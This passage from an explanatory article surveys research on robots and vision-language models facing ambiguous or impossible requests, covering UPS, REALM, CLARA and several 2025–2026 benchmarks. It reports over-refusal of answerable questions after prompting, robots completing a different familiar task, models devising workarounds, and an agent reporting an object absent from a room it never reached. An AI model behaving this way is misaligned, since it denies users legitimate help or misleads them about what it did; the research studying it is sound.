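| Cup | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Block | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Nut | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

EnsembleDAgger needed the most help on all three tasks. This fits the earlier point that policies can disagree about the motion when every motion would work.

After training on the same number of corrected attempts, UPS succeeded on 90% of clear cup requests and 80% of ambiguous ones, compared with 50% and 55% for HG-DAgger and 40% and 50% for EnsembleDAgger. Yuan and colleagues suggest that corrections from the DAgger methods may have biased the policy towards one behaviour, such as always using the same hole.

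But the DAgger robots were at a disadvantage unrelated to the quality of their corrections, because neither the base policy nor the network that corrects it receives the person's request. If requests are split evenly between two bins, even a robot that makes no handling mistakes will choose the right bin only about half the time. HG-DAgger was already at that level on the cup task. Its corrections raised the base policy's success by 15 points on clear cup requests and 20 on ambiguous ones, while retraining raised UPS's by 5 and 15. These results are good evidence for using the request, but weak evidence that UPS collects better training data.

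### More successes and more wrong actions

Retraining made the cup robot more successful, but it also made it bolder:

| Result of 20 ambiguous cup requests | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 13 | 16 |
| Correct request for an intervention | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong action | 2 | 4 |

The clear cup requests showed a similar change, with one wrong action before retraining and two afterwards. In the 40 cup trials after retraining, the robot never requested an intervention. It succeeded 34 times and acted wrongly 6 times. Under the guarantee, a correct request for an intervention counts as a correct decision, and by that measure the share of correct decisions fell from 90% to 85%.

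Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong action is. Suppose success scores 1, stopping for an intervention scores 0, and a wrong action scores −c. On ambiguous requests, the robot's expected score is 0.65 − 0.10c before retraining and 0.80 − 0.20c afterwards, so retraining helps if c is below 1.5. It clearly helps when the usual mistake is putting a cup in the wrong bin, but it may do harm when the usual mistake is spilling hot tea.

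These counts are small, and in the nut task wrong actions fell, from 20% to 15% on ambiguous requests and from 10% to 5% on clear ones. If the rise in the cup task wasn't chance, the world model is one plausible cause. It had learned from demonstrations and the original policy's motions, so it may have predicted the corrected motions less reliably.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

The guarantee assumes that the imagined outcomes match what would happen and that the VLM describes them correctly and completely. If the world model shows a glass staying in the gripper when it would slip, the robot can choose the right option and still drop the glass. If the world model wrongly shows every grasp failing, the robot will ask a person to correct motions that would have worked. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge these assumptions and attribute the lower success rates on the block and nut tasks to the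 world model's difficulty with precise contact. They suggest adding estimates of the world model's uncertainty, such as those from Mei and colleagues.

The descriptions also needed help from the researchers. For the cup task, they gave the VLM example images and the rule that, in a good grasp, the wrist camera should show only part of the cup's rim. Someone setting up an assistive robot might need to write such rules for every kind of object in the house.

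UPS can also misidentify the source of its uncertainty. It asks about the request whenever the set contains more than one option, even if the options are one motion and "none of the above". In the earlier example, a cut-off of 0.35 leaves "right hole" at 0.59 and "none of the above" at 0.41. The question is useful there because the robot can go ahead if the person is right-handed and should request an intervention if they are left-handed.

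Suppose the person says "the right hole", but the imagined images are blurred and the VLM can't tell whether the block went all the way in. The VLM might again rate the motion 0.59 and "none of the above" 0.41. UPS would ask which hole the person wants. The person would repeat "the right hole", the ratings would stay about the same, and UPS would ask again.

The formula for the ratings contains the information needed to avoid this, but UPS adds the intents together before it applies the cut-off. The total uncertainty about the best option, H(y), splits into two parts:

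H(y) = I(y; θ) + Σ_θ P(θ | L) H(y | θ)

The mutual information I(y; θ) is how much knowing the intent would reduce the robot's uncertainty about the right option. The sum is the uncertainty that would remain. The total is 0.98 bits in both examples. Knowing the intent would remove 0.69 bits in the dominant-hand example and none in the blurred example, because there the person has already stated the intent. A robot that tracked these terms separately could ask the person in the first case, and look again or simulate more attempts in the second. This would still depend on the VLM listing the right intents.

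The three rules also don't cover an empty set. With a cut-off of 0.45, no option in the dominant-hand row of the first table would pass, since the highest rating is 0.42. The robot would then have no instruction to act, ask or request an intervention.

### What ten samples can miss

UPS treats a policy as incapable when none of its ten motions fits the request. But a policy can be capable of a motion that it seldom produces. If a fraction p of its motions would fit, and the robot draws n of them independently, the chance that it sees none is (1 − p)ⁿ:

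| Share of motions that fit | None in 10 samples | None in 30 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 21% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% |

A behaviour that the policy produces 10% of the time is missing from about 35% of sets of ten samples. Steering is still useful with such a policy, because in the other 65% of cases the robot can find the rare motion and carry it out.

Suppose that, of the requests the robot might need help with, half are impossible for its policy and the other half succeed 10% of the time. If ten sampled motions all fail, the probability that the policy is incapable is 1/(1 + 0.35) = 0.74, so about a quarter of the diagnoses of incapability would be wrong. If thirty all fail, the probability rises to 0.96. Sampling twenty more motions takes computing time, but it may spare a person from steering the arm.

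After this kind of wrong diagnosis, the person has spent effort on something the robot could have done by itself. The correction still has some value, because it could make a rare behaviour common.

These mistakes don't show up in the experiments because of how the researchers labelled the cases. When a request was clear but none of the policy's sampled motions was suitable, they labelled the policy incapable, so diagnosing a capable policy as incapable after an unlucky draw counts as correct. Bad luck probably wasn't the main reason that suitable motions were missing, though. If the base policy's 35% success rate on the cup task had applied to every starting position, ten samples would all have failed only 1.3% of the time. At the placing stage, no suitable motion appeared for 10 of the 40 clear requests in calibration and 5 of the 20 in testing. The policy must therefore have been much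 worse from some positions than from others, unless the imagined outcomes were wrong.

The tests also included few incapable cases, with only five or six for the cup. Even if the robot had diagnosed five out of five correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence.

If the request is infeasible, the robot will ask for a correction that nobody can give. Checking the arm's reach before asking would catch the simplest of these cases.

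### Who can give the help

To correct the robot, a person steered its hand and gripper with a device such as a SpaceMouse, a knob that they push, pull and twist. Many people who need an assistive arm can't do this. Someone who uses a sip-and-puff device may be able to answer a question about which bin they want, but be unable to show the arm how to get there. The robot would need to request corrections from someone else, such as a carer or a remote operator.

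The person who knows the goal may therefore not be the person who can fix the motion. If so, the robot should clarify the goal with its user before it calls a carer, who might otherwise teach it to reach the wrong bin. UPS often works in this order, asking about an unclear request first and requesting an intervention only when no option fits. But when a vague request leaves only "none of the above" in the set, the carer would still have to find out what the user wanted.

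Answering questions also takes effort from the user. In the intervention rates above, a question counts as much as a single step of steering. Suppose each attempt lasts 100 steps and half the attempts include one question. If answering a question takes as much effort as nine steps of steering, UPS's rate on the cup task rises from 0.06 to 0.10, the same as HG-DAgger's. On the block task, the two methods are equal if a question takes as much effort as three steps. Answering might take far more effort for someone who types with a switch in a headrest.

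HG-DAgger requires someone to watch every attempt, a burden that its intervention rate doesn't count. *Uncertainty Comes for Free* (2025) raises a similar objection to most methods that keep a person involved. It proposes a diffusion policy that learns from existing recordings when to request help, so that a person doesn't need to supervise it all the time. The policy requests help when its uncertainty is high.

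### Choosing the least demanding help

A robot doesn't have to choose between a question and a full takeover. REALM, the method by Hagenow and Shah that reads the spread of a robot's motions, considers four possibilities. The person can do nothing, choose between a few paths, correct the motion in one or a few directions, or steer the arm completely. For each type of help m, REALM estimates how much uncertainty would remain and calculates

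V(m) = λ_m (h_max − h_m) / (h_max − h_min)

Here h_m is the average *differential entropy* after the help, a measure that grows as the possible motions become more spread out. Its highest and lowest possible values are h_max and h_min. The fraction is therefore 0 if the robot is still as unsure as it can be and 1 if the only uncertainty left comes from small errors in a person's steering. The factor λ_m is lower for help that takes more effort. Hagenow and Shah tuned these factors by hand.

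The table uses their factors with made-up values for the fraction. At a fork, the robot could take either of two clear paths. In the other case, its motions spread out in every direction.

| Type of help | λ | Fraction at a fork | Score | Fraction with a wide spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Choice between two paths | 0.954 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
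| Correction in one direction | 0.885 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Full steering | 0.862 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The robot asks the person for a choice at the fork, and for full steering when its motions are widely spread. Full steering always scores 0.862 because REALM assumes that the person knows what to do and can do it nearly perfectly. With these factors, the robot always asks for some kind of help when its own score is below 0.862 and never asks when that score is above 0.954.

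For someone who can't steer, a designer could remove full steering from the list of inputs REALM can request. In the wide-spread case, REALM would then ask for a correction in one direction. If the person can't manage that either, it would ask them to choose between two paths, which would hardly reduce the robot's uncertainty. REALM has no option to decline or to call another person. Its penalties are also based on the assumption that choosing is always easier than correcting and that correcting is easier than steering, which won't be true for everyone. Hagenow and Shah suggest that future work could adjust the penalties to each user's feedback.

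Ten people aged 20 to 47, recruited through campus mailing lists, compared REALM with a method that gave them full control whenever the robot's motions varied too much. The robot had to pick up a workpiece, fit it into a holder and drop it into a red or blue bin. It had no camera, so only the person could see where the piece was, how the holder was turned and which bin was right. Everyone completed the task with both methods, although two people had to repeat a trial. REALM took significantly less time and input, and seven of the ten preferred it. Workload and usability ratings didn't differ significantly. All the participants used a SpaceMouse, so the study doesn't show how well REALM would work for people who can't use one.

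Coloured lights near the gripper showed participants which kind of help the robot was requesting, but not why. For example, green meant full steering and red meant a choice. A red light could mean that the robot was uncertain which bin the person preferred or that it couldn't detect the colour of the workpiece. REALM uses only the shape of the uncertainty, so it can't distinguish these causes. UPS tries to identify the cause but offers only questions and full interventions. A robot could combine the two methods, for example by requesting a correction in one direction when UPS finds that no motion fits.

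Sometimes a person can help with a robot's ability without moving the robot. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) studies a feeding robot that has to pick up foods of different shapes, sizes and textures. When a food is unfamiliar, the robot can ask the person it is feeding for advice. The robot is uncertain about how to pick up the food, so asking a question can be the right response to uncertainty about feasibility too.

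Banerjee and colleagues treat the problem as a *contextual bandit*, in which the robot sees the food, picks an action and learns only how well that action worked. Their method predicts the workload of each question from its type and from the timing of earlier questions. In effect, it has to weigh a better chance of picking up the bite against that workload. Suppose advice would raise the chance from 0.6 to 0.8, and the workload penalty for a question is 0.1 after a long pause but 0.25 right after another question. The robot should ask after the pause and otherwise try on its own.

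In tests on a simulated set of foods and with 19 participants, the method balanced performance and workload better than never asking or always asking. It also adjusted its questions to the higher workload of users with limited mobility. But only one participant had severe mobility limitations, which isn't enough to show how well the workload predictions fit other people who depend on such a robot for meals.

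## How current systems respond to ambiguous and impossible requests

Besides the work on uncertainty-aware policy steering, researchers have tested how a wide range of language models and robot policies respond to unclear or impossible requests.

### Sorting commands with a language model

*CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to sort commands into clear, ambiguous and infeasible ones. The right category depends on the robot. In the paper's example, someone says "he looks tired, can you help him?" in a room with coffee and bread. A cooking robot should make coffee, a cleaning robot can't help, and a massage robot should ask for more information.

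CLARA first checks how consistently a language model responds to a command. It prompts the model for an action 15 times, each time changing the worked examples in the prompt and shuffling the list of objects. Given "pick a block", the answers might be the yellow block, then the red one, then the blue one. CLARA turns the answers into vectors and averages the distances between them, so identical answers score zero. If the average is above a threshold, CLARA treats the command as uncertain. It then prompts the model with a description of what the robot can do and a yes-or-no question about whether the robot can carry out the command. If the answer is yes, CLARA treats the command as ambiguous and has the model write a question for the person; otherwise, it treats the command as infeasible.

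CLARA's main test used about 5,200 written commands for cooking, cleaning and massage robots. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the commands, and four people checked the labels. With OpenAI's InstructGPT, CLARA's uncertainty score had an AUROC of 0.87, meaning that an uncertain command scored higher than a clear one in 87% of random pairs, where chance would be 50%. A standard measure based on the model's word probabilities did almost as well, at 0.867, but CLARA also works when those probabilities aren't available.

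CLARA classified only 71% of commands correctly, though this was much better than asking the model to choose among the three categories directly (53%) or always answering "infeasible" (37%). Some of the errors come from the threshold, which Park and colleagues set so that 80% of clear commands fall below it. About one clear command in five is therefore treated as uncertain, and the yes-or-no question can't correct this because neither answer reclassifies the command as clear.

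Another problem is that CLARA checks feasibility only when the model's answers vary. If every prompt produces "pick up the glass", CLARA treats the command as clear, even if the glass is out of reach. Consistent answers are reasonable evidence of a clear goal but poor evidence that the arm can achieve it.

### Unclear references in images and video

Later tests use pictures as well as text. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied *embodied question answering*, in which a system answers questions about a home by watching video or exploring a simulated copy. They first asked 50 people to write 500 questions about such videos, and judged that 32.4% of the questions lacked necessary information. Their benchmark, AbstainEQA, pairs 1,636 questions that a system shouldn't answer with 1,636 that it can.

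The table shows how often six models and a group of people correctly withheld an answer when they had only the video. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best overall.

| Problem with the question | Example | Average of six models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear reference | What is on the white cabinet? (There are several.) | 4.9% | 4.4% | 88.6% |
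| Personal preference | Is the painting beautiful? | 10.6% | 15.1% | 75.2% |
| False assumption | What is the teddy bear on the bed made of? (There isn't one.) | 14.9% | 39.7% | 94.2% |
| Physical action needed | What is inside the box? | 32.4% | 60.9% | 98.7% |
| Information not in the video | Who put the vase on the table? | 61.6% | 86.3% | 99.1% |

Unclear references most closely match goal uncertainty, and questions that require physical action most closely match infeasibility. All six models did worse on the unclear references. People did too, perhaps because they had to notice and remember a second cabinet, but only by about ten percentage points.

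Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, found a similar pattern with instructions for a robot arm. They took 1,250 still images from five robotics datasets. A vision-language model listed the objects in each image, fixed rules searched the list for possible problems, and templates turned those problems into 6,069 instructions. The instructions fall into three groups:

- *Reference grounding* covers objects that are missing or ambiguous, instructions such as "move that over there", and requests that depend on taste.
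- *Execution feasibility* covers objects that won't fit, abilities the robot lacks, and contradictory demands.
- *False premise* covers requests such as turning off a monitor that is already off.

The correct response to every instruction was to withhold action. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 39.0% of instructions, the highest rate of the six models. The rate was 16.5% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, a model designed for robots, and 9.2% for Qwen 3.5 27B. The average rate across the six models was 41.3% when the object was missing but only 2.6% when several objects fitted the description.

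Yeke and colleagues group missing objects with ambiguous ones, but a missing object also makes a request infeasible, since no policy can fetch a rubber duck that isn't there. If requests for missing objects count as infeasible, results on both benchmarks suggest that these models recognise impossible requests more often than ambiguous ones. There is little evidence on physical limits, though. Only 50 of the 6,069 instructions ask for something like putting a keyboard in a cup, and most of those about missing abilities concern senses such as smell. None tests whether a model takes into account that its grip often slips.

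More reasoning didn't help in either study. On AbstainEQA, the largest Qwen3-VL model withheld 31.3% of the answers it should have withheld, and its reasoning version withheld 21.7%. Higher reasoning settings also made GPT-5.4 less likely to withhold action. Yeke and colleagues suggest that the models may use the extra reasoning to devise workarounds.

GPT-5.4's most common error, with 964 cases, was picking one plausible target without asking. This isn't always a serious mistake, since someone who asks for a wooden block may not care which one they get. In another 287 cases, it proposed searching for an object that wasn't visible. The benchmark counts this as a failure, but a person may want a mobile robot to search, because the object could be just outside the picture.

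### Searching before giving up

*VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to search before it gives up. Agents navigate through scans of real buildings, following instructions that name a room and an object. A language model changed half the instructions to name a plausible object that isn't in that room, and a vision model checked that it was absent. The agent has to reach the room, look around and report "found" or "not found". Such requests are realistic, since people in a study the paper cites misremembered where an object was about once in every seven attempts.

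An agent's score on each task is

score = reached the room × right decision × C × E

The first two terms are 1 or 0, and C is the share of the room's objects that the agent has seen. E compares the length p of the agent's search with a reference length ℓ, and equals p/ℓ if the search is shorter than ℓ and ℓ/p if it is longer. An agent that makes the right decision after seeing 80% of the objects, but searches half the reference length, scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

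These are the results for 718 pairs of instructions in ten buildings that the agents hadn't seen before:

| Agent | Reached the room | Reached it and decided correctly | Correct decisions among those that reached it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NavGPT | 8.2% | 5.4% | 66% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.4% | 22.0% | 56% | 1.5% |
| MapGPT | 30.0% | 14.0% | 47% | 3.2% |
| DUET | 53.8% | 33.8% | 63% | 4.2% |
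| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 41.4% | 66% | 5.6% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 6.1% |

DUET is a trained navigation model. ROAM, Su and colleagues' system, uses a version of DUET to reach the room and a language model to search it. An agent that always answered "not found" would be right about half the time, so even the best agents made only moderately good decisions once they were in the right room. The average scores were very low partly because the scoring formula is strict. With GPT-4o, ROAM made more correct decisions than with GPT-3.5 but scored lower because its searches were more than twice as long.

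Su and colleagues also examined cases in which ROAM reported "not found" although the object was there, but they don't say how often this happened. ROAM had failed to reach the right room in 55.7% of these cases, had trouble recognising the object in 31.0%, and searched poorly in 13.3%. In most cases, then, it treated its own navigation failure as a problem with the request. A person who hears that there is no cup in the kitchen could reasonably stop looking there, even though the robot never entered it.

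### Robots that keep moving

A system that answers in words can state that it won't act, but many vision-language-action models produce only movements, so an observer has to judge from the movements whether the robot has stopped pursuing a task.

Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, compared pairs of simulated attempts by eight such models. In one attempt the instruction was valid. In the other, the robot started from the same position, but the researchers had changed the instruction so that nobody could carry it out. They built 1,413 of these conflicts and tried each from five starting arrangements. The table shows averages over the eight models. The last column is the share of attempts in which the robot completed the original task anyway:

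| Conflict | Valid instruction | Broken instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction contradicts itself | 90.5% | 69.9% |
| It names an object that isn't there | 89.8% | 64.3% |
| It describes a false spatial relation | 89.7% | 51.0% |
| It asks for something physically impossible | 91.6% | 46.6% |

When the request was physically impossible, the robots often carried out the familiar task instead. Someone who asks for a missing object might therefore get a different one.

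A robot that fails a task may still have tried to do it. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 78.7% to 22.5% when the instructions were broken. To check whether this drop reflected caution, Hou and colleagues looked at attempts that failed after the matching valid attempt had succeeded. In these, OpenVLA's hand still covered on average 69% of its usual approach towards the original object, and its movements were only 37% smaller. For a robot that stayed still, those figures would be 0% and 100%. Across all eight models, the hand covered 59% to 74% of the usual approach, and movements shrank by 13% to 37%. Hou and colleagues call this *failed persistence*. Individual attempts varied a lot around these averages, so some may have been closer to real stops.

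They also report that the hand's path over the first 20 actions stayed similar to its path for the valid instruction, with similarity averaging at least 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 for every model. This is weaker evidence because both paths start at the same point. If the hand normally moved 10 centimetres in those 20 actions, a motionless hand would still score at least 0.6 under their formula.

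The benchmark contains no ambiguous requests, so it can't show whether moving robots handle unclear goals worse than impossible ones. Yuan and colleagues' trials included both ambiguous requests and incapable policies, but too few incapable policies to answer this question.

### Refusing feasible requests

The simplest way to get more refusals is to change the prompt. When Yeke and colleagues added examples and a policy for when to withhold action, the refusal rate rose from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics-ER and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. But the robot shouldn't carry out any of the requests in their benchmark, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%.

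AbstainEQA also includes questions that the system should answer. With a short prompt about when to abstain, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 75.9% of the questions it should decline, up from 28.6%. The reported precision implies that it also declined about 58% of the questions it should answer, up from 9%. With a more detailed prompt, an agent that explored simulated homes declined 99.5% of the questions it should decline and, by the same calculation, essentially all of those it should answer. The models in the Yes-Man study are much stronger and may be more selective.

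Prompting robot policies to check instructions had mixed effects. With this prompt, OpenVLA completed the original task 5.4 percentage points less often when the instruction was broken and 20.2 points less often when it was valid. π0-FAST's completion rate fell by 20.8 points with broken instructions and 38.8 points with valid ones. The other six models changed less or inconsistently.

Training on examples of good and bad questions gives better test results, but the gains may not carry over to real homes. After Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it declined 83% of the bad questions in their test set, up from 27%, while the share of good questions it declined rose only from about 8% to 10%. But a version trained with random images did almost as well, and so did a simple classifier that only counted words. The models had probably learned that questions with words such as "who" tended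 to be bad. In a real home, the same question may be answerable in one room and not in another.

A classifier's accuracy can transfer poorly to a new type of robot. On CLARA's dataset, a small text classifier trained on 1,000 labelled commands named the right category 92.6% of the time. When Park and colleagues trained it on two types of robot and tested it on the third, its average accuracy was 33%.

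In *RationalVLA*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to carry out some instructions and refuse others. A vision-language model reads the instruction and produces one of two markers. The "act" marker carries information about the task to a separate motion policy, while the "reject" marker becomes a vector of zeros that stops the arm. The training data mixed ordinary demonstrations with instructions from the researchers' benchmark, RAMA, which contains more than 14,000 defective instructions. These name a colour, shape or object that isn't there, ask for a movement the arm can't make, are unsafe, or make no sense.

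In simulation, each test began with a defective instruction, followed by up to five ordinary tasks in unfamiliar wording. RationalVLA completed an average of 2.26 tasks in a row. A system that used GPT-4o to filter out defective instructions, then passed the rest to the same kind of motion policy, averaged 1.30.

However, little of this advantage seems to come from refusing. Without the defective instruction, RationalVLA completed 2.48 tasks and the motion policy behind the filter completed 1.42. The defective instruction reduced performance by about 9% for RationalVLA and 8% for the filtered system. RationalVLA was mainly better at understanding the unfamiliar wording of the tasks that followed.

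With familiar wording, RationalVLA completed the first task in 95.7% of tests, so it wrongly refused that feasible request in at most 4.3%. It completed slightly more tasks in a row than the motion policy alone (3.53 compared with 3.35). With unfamiliar wording, it failed the first task in 19.1% of tests, but Song and colleagues don't report how many of those failures were refusals.

In one task with a real arm, the robot had to reject an instruction to put a watermelon in a bowl because the watermelon was out of reach, then stack two bowls. It succeeded in 90% of about 20 attempts, the same rate as for stacking the bowls without the impossible instruction. This is useful evidence, but a single instruction isn't enough to show whether the robot judges reach well in general.

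### Asking when the robot should decline

Most of these tests can't show whether a system asks a question when it should decline, because they don't score the two responses separately:

| Study | Setting | Includes ambiguous requests | Includes feasible requests | Scores asking and declining separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Text, a simulated arm, and a real robot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
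| Song and colleagues | Simulated and real arms in motion | No | Yes | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Video and simulated navigation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Su and colleagues | Simulated navigation | No | Yes | No |
| Yeke and colleagues | Still images | Yes | No | No |
| Hou and colleagues | Simulated arms in motion | No | Yes | No |

CLARA sometimes asked for clarification when it should have declined. When someone told a cooking robot to clean the kitchen after cooking a meal, CLARA classified the command as ambiguous, even though the robot couldn't clean. Park and colleagues attribute this mistake to the familiar word "cooking". CLARA also rejected "give a massage in the kitchen" as infeasible for a massage robot, when it should have asked who wanted the massage. Park and colleagues don't report how common either kind of mistake was. In 18 handover tests with a real robot, CLARA named the right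 category 89% of the time, but only six of those commands were infeasible.

CLARA also asked some unnecessary questions. On simulated tasks with blocks and bowls, it asked questions about 72% of the ambiguous commands and 27% of the clear ones. With one question allowed per task, the success rate on ambiguous commands rose from 16.6% to 55.6%. On clear commands it barely changed, from 38.3% to 39.8%.

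Park and colleagues also demonstrated CLARA in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks where the agent has to look for objects. When told to put "something" in a drawer, CLARA sensibly asked what to put there, and the person answered "saltshaker". CLARA checked one worktop, moved to another, and then asked where the saltshaker was. In a separate run, it had found the saltshaker by searching the kitchen without help. Park and colleagues acknowledge that CLARA treats doubt about an object's location as if the command were ambiguous. They suggest that future systems should distinguish ambiguity in the command from ambiguity in planning, and limits of the environment from limits of the robot.

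In the same simulation, CLARA correctly rejected a command to do laundry, but its uncertainty score of 1.538 barely exceeded the threshold of 1.5. If the score had been below 1.5, CLARA would have started the task without checking whether the robot could do it.
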